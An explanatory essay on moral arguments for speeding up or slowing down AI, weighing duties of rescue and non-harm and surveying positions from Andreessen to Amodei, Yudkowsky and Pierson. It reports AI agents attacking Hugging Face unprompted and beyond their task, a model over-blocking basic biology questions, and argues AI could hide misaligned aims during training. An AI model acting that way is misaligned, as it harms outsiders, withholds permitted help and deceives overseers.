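# Moral imperative arguments for speeding up or slowing down AI

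## The parts of a moral imperative argument

A moral imperative argument about artificial intelligence is an argument that morality requires some policy on AI because of what its makers and regulators owe to a particular group of people. People on both sides of the dispute over how fast AI should be developed often make such arguments. Accelerationists want advanced AI to arrive as fast as possible, or at least faster than it otherwise would, and they often point to sick people who may die before AI finds a cure. Some skeptics of acceleration fear a catastrophe, while others care more about harms that AI already causes or doubt that the promised benefits will come. The dispute is mostly about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, but it also covers less capable systems.

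The same person can be moved by arguments both for speeding up AI and for slowing it down. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or hands the technology to authoritarian powers, but that "building it too fast is reckless".

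### Four premises for speed, and four for slowing down

Written out in full, the argument for speed runs like this:

1. Advanced AI would prevent a great harm.
2. A given policy delays advanced AI.
3. Those who could prevent a great harm at acceptable cost must do so.
4. No stronger duty stands against doing so in this case.

Therefore the policy is wrong.

People who make the argument in public usually state its first two claims, which are factual, and leave the rest unspoken. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts the harm at 170,000 deaths a day from disease, aging and other causes, and holds that superintelligence could devise cures for all diseases and restore old people to youthful vigor. A death toll alone doesn't establish what anyone must do, so the argument also needs its principle about rescue.

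The best-known version of that principle comes from Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972). Singer argued that a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are insignificant compared with a child's death. He stated the principle in two forms. In the stronger form, people ought to prevent something bad whenever they can do so without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance. In the weaker form, they ought to prevent something very bad when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He held that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help weakens the obligation.

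The phrase "acceptable cost" leaves unclear which of these two principles applies. Suppose that faster AI would bring cures sooner but also put many people out of work. Lost livelihoods are morally significant, so the weaker principle creates no duty to go faster. The stronger principle still requires going faster if the deaths the cures would prevent are much worse than the unemployment.

Many philosophers accept a narrower duty than Singer's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics* describes one influential proposal, under which a person must help when someone faces a serious loss, the help is necessary to prevent it, the help is likely to work, and the helper runs no significant risk and bears a burden smaller than the benefit. The passer-by at the pond easily meets these conditions. A government deciding whether to let a company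 train a larger model may not meet them, because ordinary research might find the cure anyway and the model might not find it. The proposal also covers only risks and burdens to the helper, whereas the harms people fear most from AI would fall on everyone else. Singer's principle covers those harms, since he counts causing something comparably bad as a sacrifice. In the four-premise form, they fall under the last premise, which concerns stronger duties.

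Some philosophers deny that there is any general duty to help. Bernard Gert held that, outside special roles such as a doctor's, morality forbids causing harm and encourages doing good but does not require it. A less sweeping position limits the duty to people with whom the helper has some special relation. Murphy (2020), in *Help and beneficence*, points out that this narrower duty doesn't easily account for emergencies in which someone could save a stranger's life with little sacrifice, and that more demanding views handle emergencies well but make it very hard to say how much a person must give up. Anyone who argues for speeding up AI on the basis of a duty of rescue takes a side in this dispute, at least implicitly.

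The argument for slowing down has the same frame:

1. Advanced AI, built at its present pace, threatens a great harm.
2. A given policy of delay would prevent that harm or make it less likely.
3. Those who could prevent a great harm at acceptable cost must do so.
4. No stronger duty stands against doing so in this case.

Therefore morality requires the policy.

Both sides can accept the same principle about rescue. They disagree about facts, such as how likely a catastrophe is, how much good the technology will do, and whether delay would make anyone safer. These facts depend partly on what people do. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI development is not a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because builders and governments can change the odds. If he is right, the cases for and against delay depend on how people would use the extra time and how carefully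 they would build without it.

Advocates of speed also tend to focus on people who are old or ill now, while advocates of caution tend to focus on everyone alive and their descendants.

The arguments for speeding up and slowing down also differ in the duties they can appeal to. The duty of beneficence, which is the duty to help others, is distinct from the duty not to harm them. A developer who releases a system that kills people has harmed them, and most moral views treat that as worse than failing to save them. A skeptic of acceleration can therefore object to the developer's conduct without relying on any principle about rescue. On Gert's view, the argument for speed fails but this objection stands. The objection applies less neatly to a legislator who might stop the developer, because Gert classes preventing harm as a kind of helping, so the legislator's duty would have to come from the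 office. An accelerationist may also reply that a ban is itself an act that harms patients.

### Duties that other duties can outweigh

The arguments cannot both succeed on the same policy, because the last premise of each contradicts something the other depends on. Their other premises can all be true together. The British philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) supplied the standard way of describing such a situation. He distinguished a prima facie duty, now often called a pro tanto duty, from a duty proper, or duty all things considered. A pro tanto duty is a real moral reason that other moral reasons can outweigh. Ross explains in *What Makes Right Actions Right* that an act is a duty in this sense because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and that it would be a duty proper if nothing else about it were morally significant.

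The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *William David Ross* (2010) illustrates the idea with someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and comes upon an accident on the way. This person knows first aid and could keep the victims alive until the paramedics arrive, but only by missing the friend. Ross judges that helping the victims is the person's duty, all things considered. The promise was still a genuine reason to meet the friend, but the reason to help the victims outweighed it.

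Ross listed five basic duties: to keep promises, to repair wrongs one has done, to return favors, to do as much good as possible, and not to harm others. He held that the duty not to harm outweighs the duty to do good unless the good very substantially exceeds the harm. He also thought that a small gain doesn't justify breaking a promise. If keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good and breaking it would produce 101 for James, one should keep it, though a much larger difference could change the answer. Ross's view can therefore support either side of the AI debate, because a slightly better total doesn't justify harming people but a large enough benefit could.

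Ross offered no formula for weighing duties against each other. A person studies the situation and forms a "considered opinion (it is never more)" about which duty is the most pressing. John Rawls complained that a theory with no criteria for weighing its principles is only half a conception. Ross thought loyalty to the facts of moral life mattered more than a symmetrical system. Anyone who uses his method to reach a verdict on AI is relying on an opinion about how much each duty weighs, and other careful people may weigh them differently.

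The claims about harm, delay and rescue establish at most a pro tanto duty, meaning one that a stronger duty can override. If a policy leads to deaths and there is a duty of rescue, there is a real moral reason against that policy, and if haste endangers everyone, there is a real moral reason against haste. To conclude that either is wrong overall, an argument also needs the premise that no stronger duty overrides that reason. Supporting this premise requires a survey of all the opposing considerations, which slogans about lives lost or lives at risk generally omit.

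The word "imperative" also implies that failing to act would be wrong. If there is merely a good reason to fund faster AI research, a legislature that declines to do so has only passed up a benefit. Philosophers call an act supererogatory when, in Singer's words, it would be "good to do, but not wrong not to do". His essay tried to show that famine relief is a duty instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes beneficence as a continuum that runs from weak obligations, such as helping a stranger through a heavy door, through strict ones, such as aiding an injured person in the next seat, to heroic acts that nobody has to perform. An accelerationist who has shown that faster AI would do enormous good still has to show that pursuing it is obligatory. A skeptic who wants a slowdown that requires sacrifices must likewise show that it is obligatory, except where the complaint is that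 someone is causing harm.

### Counting outcomes and counting people

Nobody knows how advanced AI will turn out, so both sides reason with probabilities. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The ranking of outcomes also depends on whose welfare counts. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people, which in the timing debate means people alive now. On an impersonal view, the welfare of people who might come to exist counts too, whoever they turn out to be.

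Suppose that the average person alive has 40 years left, that a new AI system would raise this to 60 if it worked, and that the system has a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone. (The lifespans come from one of the more modest cases in Bostrom's paper; the risk is invented.) Launching the system gives each person an expected 0.9 × 60 = 54 years, against 40 without it. Someone who counts only people alive now, and cares only about expected years of life, should launch it.

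If we also assume that a perfectly safe version will be ready once everyone now alive has died, and that a hundred later generations of the same size will live 90 years each if humanity survives, then a further 9,000 years of life are at stake for each person living today. Launching now gives 0.9 × (60 + 9,000) = 8,154 expected years and waiting gives 40 + 9,000 = 9,040, so the impersonal view favors waiting. But if no version would ever be available later, and people without it lived 70 years each, waiting would give only 7,040 years and the impersonal view would favor launching.

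Bostrom's paper adopts the person-affecting view for the sake of analysis. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom finds this very uncharacteristic of Bostrom, whose earlier work stressed the well-being of quadrillions of future people. Bostrom cautions that judging which timeline is best all things considered would require weighing other important factors. A policy on AI may also change who comes to exist, which raises the non-identity problem, the puzzle of how a choice can be worse for someone who would not have existed without it.

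A higher expected value does not always make a gamble reasonable. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining lifespan on heads and kills them at once on tails. They may refuse even if heads also adds a bonus year, although the flip then offers more expected years than refusing it. People who turn it down value the years they already have more than the extra ones, and anyone proposing a theory of what is owed to them has to decide whether to respect that preference.

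### The policies that "delay" can mean

The argument for speed is a moral objection to "a given policy" of delay, which can be any policy that makes advanced AI arrive, or reach its users, later. Proposals for delay differ in what they would stop and for how long.

The most far-reaching proposal is a ban on superintelligence. A group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for one in October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The ban has no end date, so it could last a few years or indefinitely.

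A pause in training is narrower. A 2023 open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. It did not ask them to stop using existing models.

In September 2026, Amodei proposed slowing the pace of AI development. The Indian Express quotes him as saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to help develop ways to set the pace. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to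 pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause. Later, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses pacing the frontier in general separately from a "speed limit" meant to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

A government or company can also let developers build a system but make them wait before deploying it. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI delayed the full rollout of its model GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after US officials judged the model's capabilities to be a concern. Bostrom argues for reaching the capability quickly, but he favors a wait of this kind in many of the scenarios he models. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the actual system to examine, so a pause of months or a few years at that point would improve safety more than the same pause earlier. He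 summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". People who cite his death toll against every form of delay leave out his support for waiting before deployment.

Finally, some rules apply to particular products. A drug that AI helped design must still pass clinical trials before doctors can prescribe it, and the trials take years even if the design was quick.

An objection to one of these policies may not apply to another. Suppose an oncologist opposes delay because a specialized AI tool could find a treatment for a cancer within five years. This objection applies to the proposed ban on superintelligence only if the treatment depends on superintelligence or on the work of building it. The Future of Life Institute's statement begins by acknowledging that AI tools may bring unprecedented health, and the institute's release *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists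 call for a prohibition* also distinguishes such tools from superintelligence. The objection applies to a pause in training only if the tool needs a larger model than those already running. It applies directly to lengthy trials for the finished drug, since patients would be waiting for a treatment that exists, and shortening those trials would bring superintelligence no closer.

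## Who claims a duty to speed up and who claims a duty to slow down

### Andreessen and the accelerationists

The best-known statement that slowing AI is morally wrong comes from *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023). He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls deaths that a suppressed AI would have prevented "a form of murder". His examples of common causes of death that AI could prevent include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

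When Andreessen uses the word "murder," he accuses those who delay AI of breaking the duty not to harm, which is weightier than the duty to help. If he is right, a regulator can't defend a delay by saying that nobody has to help everyone. Philosophers dispute whether delaying a cure can amount to killing, and Andreessen offers no argument that it does.

Reporters took the line as an attack on regulation, as in 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*. Andreessen's wording is slightly narrower. He says that any deceleration leads to deaths, but he uses "murder" only where someone has prevented the AI from existing. On his view, a safety test that holds back a finished model for a month would lead to deaths without clearly being murder.

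Andreessen defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development" and wants free markets to direct it. He also wants to abandon the Precautionary Principle, roughly the idea that people should hold back a new technology until there is good evidence that it is safe, though he doesn't single out a law to repeal. He calls the principle "deeply immoral" and says it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power. He also looks beyond today's patients, writing "We owe the past, and the future" and hoping for a population of 50 billion or more.

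The manifesto is weakest on the last premise of the argument for speed, that no stronger duty conflicts with speeding up. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names of a "demoralization campaign" against technology, and promises to explain to worried people that their fears are unwarranted. He doesn't estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so he gives a reader who puts it at one in ten no reason to lower that figure. He cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value, and concludes that innovation in a market is "inherently philanthropic, by a 50:1 ratio". But the ratio describes how makers and users divide the gains, and a technology with a high ratio could still harm people who neither make nor use it.

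Andreessen denies that his philosophy is political or utopian, but Meyer (2023) said it was both in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. Andreessen's investment firm still promotes the manifesto, and on January 1, 2026 it reposted Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) podcast episode about it, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

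The manifesto ends with a list of "patron saints", headed by two pseudonymous accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. The people behind them founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement for faster technological growth. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) bases the case for speed on thermodynamics. They argue that the universe favors forms of life and intelligence that capture more free energy, and that people should help this process along. They profess no special loyalty to biological minds. Such an accelerationist might accept a future in which AI replaced humanity, while Andreessen says the union of technology and markets may be "the most pro-human thing there is". The thermodynamic argument also needs a moral premise, because a physical tendency doesn't oblige anyone to promote it.

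Heads of AI companies usually talk about patients and children instead. In *Abundant Intelligence*, a September 2025 blog post, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested that with ten gigawatts of computing capacity, AI might find a cure for cancer or provide a personal tutor for every student on earth. He argued for building more capacity because a shortage would force a choice between the two, a choice he said nobody wants to make. Someone could accept this argument for more data centers and still oppose superintelligence, since tutoring doesn't obviously require it. A year later Altman said he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

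Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Donald Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins". On its face this is a claim about national advantage, but it becomes a moral imperative argument if a president owes citizens protection from a rival that would abuse its lead. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of governing the technology.

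### Amodei's case for speed with care

Amodei shares the accelerationists' concern for patients, but he has come to favor a slower pace. Many of the medical promises in this debate come from his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He argued that powerful AI could speed up biological discovery at least tenfold and fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster*. He discussed cancer, infectious diseases, genetic disorders, heart disease and diabetes, and thought people might live longer.

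These forecasts assume that people handle AI well. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls his 2024 essay "the dream of a civilization that had made it through to adulthood", meaning one that had addressed the risks and used AI with skill and compassion. People who cite the 2024 essay simply as an argument for speed omit this condition.

The forecasts are also uncertain. In July 2026, Amodei told the health news site STAT that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress every year, IBTimes UK reports. He blamed the limits of current models, researchers' ability to use them, and scientific infrastructure. But in November he told investors in Anthropic's planned share offering that AI could cure cancer within a decade. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, and other doctors called that timeline impossible.

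In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei appeals to humanity as a whole, which he describes as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman intelligence would do civilization-level damage unless people intervened quickly and well. The dangers he discussed include AI systems that act against their makers, weapons of mass destruction, authoritarian control, economic disruption and extreme concentrations of wealth.

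At that point Amodei proposed laws on transparency, research into how models work internally, coordination among companies, and progressive taxation, but not a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, complained that Amodei caricatured people more worried than he was and ended by affirming his own commitment to racing. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a full day to say hello to another tree.

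By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that the companies themselves must slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. First, AI had begun to help build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to and the attack was unrelated to their task. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

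He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models, he says, are "an almost endless gold mine of insight". His plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
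- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei repeats that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and says he feels the urgency personally, having survived an early-stage cancer. He says that progress "will still seem fast" and that pacing AI aims at safety "while still achieving its benefits". If the extra year or two he hopes for delayed every cure by the same amount, the cures he expects in five to ten years would come in six to twelve. The delay could be shorter, because laboratory experiments and clinical trials take time however fast the models improve. Humanity would still get the cures, but some patients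 would die before they came, as Amodei's father did.

In Part 2 of the essay, published at the end of November 2026, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. If Anthropic came to believe that people could not build it safely, he writes, "we would stop". His opposition to a pause therefore depends on a factual judgment about safety, which new evidence could change. He proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, along with the speed limit on self-improvement and a slower pace for the leading models.

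Some of Amodei's critics doubt his motives. According to The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch*, Anthropic raised $30 billion seventeen days after *The Adolescence of Technology* appeared, and the essay served as a "pitch deck" as well as a warning. The timing shows that his warnings did not scare investors away, but it does not show that he wrote them to attract money. Andreessen has a financial interest too, since his firm invests in technology companies. These interests do not refute either man's moral argument, but they are a reason to be careful with their forecasts, which readers mostly cannot check.

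Some people who want AI to arrive quickly support a slower pace. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, sums up the idea as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". On this view, a careful pace is the quickest route to the benefits. An accelerationist could accept this reasoning if, for example, a serious accident would lead governments to shut down development for years.

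### Calls for a ban or a long delay

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* appeared in September 2025, want an international halt to the race toward superintelligence. They have in mind a duty to everyone now alive, so their argument doesn't depend on the welfare of future generations.

Soares explained the reasoning on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an analogy to human evolution. Early humans evolved a liking for sweet and fatty foods, which led them to eat well in their environment. Once people were clever enough to invent Oreos and Doritos, the same liking led them to eat badly. Similarly, a weak AI in training might do mostly what its developers want while its aims differ slightly from theirs. When the AI becomes much smarter and has more options, those differences could become enormous.

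The analogy shows how good behavior in training could mislead developers, but not that it will. Evolution couldn't inspect and correct human desires, whereas developers can try to do that with AI. Amodei relies on this difference when he says that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully people train a model and how well they can examine its inner workings. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think anyone currently knows how to do this well enough for superintelligence. Much of the disagreement about a ban is over whether they are right.

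In a forum post opposing a pause, *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) reverses the title of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, writing that "if no one builds it, everyone dies". The post argues that AI is advancing quickly because investors are pouring in money, and that their enthusiasm would be hard to revive once lost. A pause would then probably become a long "AI winter", with progress depending on the gradual improvement of computer chips. The moral objection is that a pause meant to last two years might in practice delay AI's benefits by decades. This objection is weaker if investors would return quickly, which they might do if they still expected large profits.

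In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for putting off superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can slow it down until the world is ready.

The group replied to Amodei's second essay the day after he published it. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction. He recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China still seemed determined to race, he says the United States should resume, but as slowly as it could without losing.

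Amodei and Lifland disagree about how long it will take to make AI safe. Lifland doubts that the extra year or two Amodei hopes for would be enough for researchers to know with high confidence how to make superintelligence share human aims. He thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. He concludes that the United States can't do this alone, because its lead over China is much shorter than that. A longer delay would also make more patients wait, so it would have to reduce risk by more to be justified.

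The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban with conditions for lifting it instead of an end date. Its signatories worry about lost livelihoods, freedom and dignity as well as extinction. By making public support one of the conditions, they treat the public as entitled to be consulted as well as protected. The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for much less, but its signatories build the technology themselves.

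Religious leaders have mostly spoken about AI's effects on dignity, work and young people. Two days after his election in May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that AI poses new challenges for the defense of human dignity, justice and labor. The following month, in a message to a conference on AI in Rome, he expressed concern about its possible effects on children's intellectual and neurological development. He did not call for AI development to speed up or slow down in either statement. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who has advised the Vatican on AI, went further by signing the Statement on Superintelligence.

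### A patient who would rather wait

The computer scientist Emma Pierson has a personal stake in the promised cures because she carries a mutation that gives her a very high risk of several cancers, including breast and ovarian cancer. In June 2026 she explained why she hopes for delays anyway, in an Atlantic article titled *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. Surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier, when she was 35. Carriers of her mutation have a one-in-four risk of breast cancer by age 40, and her mother, who also carries it, was diagnosed at 45. Amodei was once her mentor, and they met because both wanted to use AI to detect cancer.

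Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. AI does best in fields such as chess, where a program can play against itself endlessly and see exactly what happens. Cancer researchers have limited data, depend on slow experiments and trials, and can't ethically experiment on patients at will. She adds that doctors and scientists have yet to make full use of the AI they already have, including AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures.

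Pierson writes that she would cheer for more powerful AI if its only result were a cure for cancer. Her main objection is to its other effects. She cites the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5 as evidence that institutions aren't ready. Anthropic feared that people might use the model to make biological weapons, so it blocked most basic biology questions, which left the model less useful for cancer research than its weaker predecessors. A couple of days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down entirely. This suggests that a hasty release can delay medical benefits as well as create risks. Pierson concludes that she would accept a longer wait if it gave society time to deal with the effects on work, inequality, surveillance and war, according to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026).

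Pierson's essay answers the common charge that people who favor delay risk only other people's lives. But she can give up only her own claim to a faster cure, not that of a stranger who has the same mutation and wants the cure as soon as possible, so the essay doesn't settle what other patients are owed. She also doesn't believe Amodei's forecasts, so she expects to lose less by waiting than they imply.

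The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares her doubts but feels more urgency about the goal. In *F Cancer*, he writes that cancer killed his mother and several friends. He calls Amodei's claims about doubling human lifespan within a decade "deluded", but says of beating cancer that "the sooner we get there the better". He wants different kinds of AI that can reason better about chemistry and biology, and reforms in how companies develop and test drugs, so someone could share his view and still see little medical reason to speed up work on today's chatbots.

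### People whom AI harms already

Other skeptics of acceleration think that arguments about cures and extinction both distract from injustices happening now. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres set out this position in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for a family of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, that Gebru and Torres trace to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the race to build human-level AI harms marginalized groups and concentrates power, while its leaders escape accountability by talking about safety and benefits to humanity. They want engineers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because people can test such systems properly.

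Gebru and three co-authors had made a related complaint about the 2023 open letter for a pause. They replied that its signatories ignored harms companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data without permission. The four wanted regulation that protects those people. A pause in training would do little for them, since existing products would stay on sale.

This position is directed equally at accelerationists and at people who fear extinction. It is strongest against someone who uses a distant benefit or danger to excuse harm they could stop today. A company can try to cure cancer without underpaying the workers who label its data, so the cure can't justify the low pay. The position is weaker as a reason to ignore future dangers. A government can protect workers and also require safety tests, and a harm isn't larger than a possible future one just because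 it is already happening.

Some of these critics also deny that the feared systems are possible. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI can't create superintelligence but can do damage by trying. In TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems*, a columnist points to lost jobs, wasted resources, wealth concentrated among the rich and people's declining ability to tell what is true. The columnist also argues that AI can't decide to destroy humanity because it has no mind. Even if that is correct, it offers limited reassurance, because agents attacked Hugging Face whether or not they had minds.

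Doubts about the promised cures give these critics another argument. In the Center for Humane Technology podcast *Why Superintelligence Won’t Cure Cancer* (2026), the physician Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute disputes that superintelligence will cure cancer. If it will, then anyone who slows it down seems to be "letting people die", as the podcast's introduction puts it. Javorsky has pointed out that new antibiotics make little money because doctors must use them sparingly to prevent resistance, as Marcus recounts. She also mentions tanespimycin, a drug that was difficult to produce and whose patent was running out, so further investment was hard to justify. More intelligence would not have changed the patent, but it might have made the drug cheaper to produce, so examples like this reduce the expected benefit of AI without removing it.

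### The same people on both sides

The table lists the main positions with the people each speaker is most concerned to protect.

| Speaker | Date | People with a claim | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | October 2023 | People who would die of causes that AI could fix; future generations | No deceleration; abandon the Precautionary Principle |
| Founders of e/acc | 2022 | Intelligent life in general, human or not | Faster technological growth |
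| Altman | September 2025 | Patients and students | More computing capacity; a year later, pacing |
| Amodei | 2024 to November 2026 | Patients; humanity as a whole | A slower pace with outside evaluators, but no pause |
| wolajacy | November 2026 | Everyone who will die without superintelligence | No pause |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | September 2025 | Everyone alive | An international halt |
| Signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | The public, whose support they require | A ban until experts and the public agree |
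| AI Futures Project (Lifland) | July and December 2026 | Everyone, in a world that needs time to prepare | A pause now; superintelligence no earlier than 2040 |
| Pierson, in The Atlantic | June 2026 | People exposed to AI's wider effects | Slower development and release |
| Gebru and Torres | 2024 | Workers and marginalized groups | Testable systems for defined tasks |

Advocates of opposite policies often argue on behalf of the same people. Yudkowsky and wolajacy both say that everyone will die if the other side gets its way. Naming the people at risk therefore doesn't show which policy would protect them.

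The speakers also disagree about who has to act. Amodei accepts some obligations for Anthropic alone but thinks slowing the whole field requires other companies and governments. Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that a company that holds back gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and best researchers. No company therefore wants to slow down first, even if all of them believe a slowdown would make AI safer. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

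This gives companies a partial excuse, because one company's restraint might protect nobody if a rival would build the same system a month later. It doesn't excuse a company from taking measures that work without the rival's cooperation, such as securing its own agents so that they can't attack outsiders, or from supporting rules that would bind everyone. Rodriguez adds that governments could stop companies from building more powerful models while leaving today's in use, and that researchers have barely begun to exploit what today's models could do for medicine.

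## How the deaths caused by delay are counted

Andreessen says that slowing AI causes deaths, but he doesn't say how many. Bostrom cites a death toll of 170,000 people a day from all causes, or about 62 million a year. A one-year delay could cause at most that many deaths, and only if superintelligence would have prevented every one of them.

### From deaths in a year to deaths caused by a delay

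To find how many deaths a one-year delay causes, multiply the 62 million by three fractions:

- **The share of deaths that the technology could avert.** Most people who die today die of aging or other medical problems, so a superintelligence that could reverse aging might avert most deaths. An AI that could cure only a few cancers would avert far fewer.
- **The chance that it works.** The technology might never produce the treatments, or it might cause a catastrophe instead. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in ten can't set this fraction above 0.9.
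- **The share of the delay that reaches patients.** If holding back AI for a year makes patients wait ten weeks longer for treatment, this fraction is about 0.2.

If the fractions were, for illustration, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, their product would be 0.05, and a one-year delay would cause about 3.1 million deaths, roughly five times as many as malaria causes each year. An optimist who chose 0.9, 0.8 and 1 would get about 45 million deaths, and a skeptic who chose 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 would get about 370,000. Nobody has measured any of these fractions for superintelligence, so the total depends mostly on which values a person finds plausible.

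The deaths caused by a one-year delay would be spread over several years. Suppose AI's treatments would save nobody in their first year, one million people in the second, two million in the third and three million in every year after that. If everything happens a year later, one million more people die in each of the second, third and fourth years, and none after that. The total is three million, the number of people saved in one year at the full rate. A delay would therefore still cause deaths if the cures were ten years away, but those deaths would come later.

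### When a delay saves more lives than it costs

A delay can also save lives if it makes human extinction less likely. About 8.2 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million lives in expectation. If a one-year delay causes 62 million deaths, it must lower the chance of extinction by about 0.76 percentage points (62 million divided by 8.2 billion) to save as many lives as it loses. If it causes 3.1 million deaths, it must lower the chance by about 0.04 points.

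| Reduction in extinction risk from a one-year delay | Expected lives saved | If the delay costs 62 million lives | If the delay costs 3.1 million lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 points | 0.8 million | Costs more than it saves | Costs more than it saves |
| 0.1 points | 8.2 million | Costs more than it saves | Saves more than it costs |
| 1 point | 82 million | Saves more than it costs | Saves more than it costs |

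Someone who expects a year of safety research to lower the risk from 10% to 9% should favor the delay on either count, but if they expect it to lower the risk only to 9.9%, they have to decide which count is closer to the truth.

The same arithmetic limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If someone puts the total risk at 2%, removing it entirely would justify a delay of less than three years on the full count, or up to about 53 years on the reduced count.

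These figures assume that the delay makes AI safer. Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good, and a pause that raised the risk would add expected deaths from extinction to the deaths during the delay. The figures also count lives rather than years of life, so an 85-year-old who dies during the delay counts the same as a child who would die in an extinction. Counting years of life can give a very different result.

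### Why cures may not be delayed as long as AI

After a discovery, researchers have to test the treatment in clinical trials, companies have to manufacture it, and somebody has to pay for it. The time this takes does not in itself lower the third fraction. If trials take seven years, a drug that AI discovers in 2031 instead of 2030 reaches patients in 2038 instead of 2037, so they still wait the whole extra year.

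The third fraction is lower when something other than discovery determines when patients get the drug. For example, if the only factory able to make the drug will open in 2038 whatever happens, patients get it in 2038 whether AI discovers it in 2030 or 2031, and the delay does them no harm.

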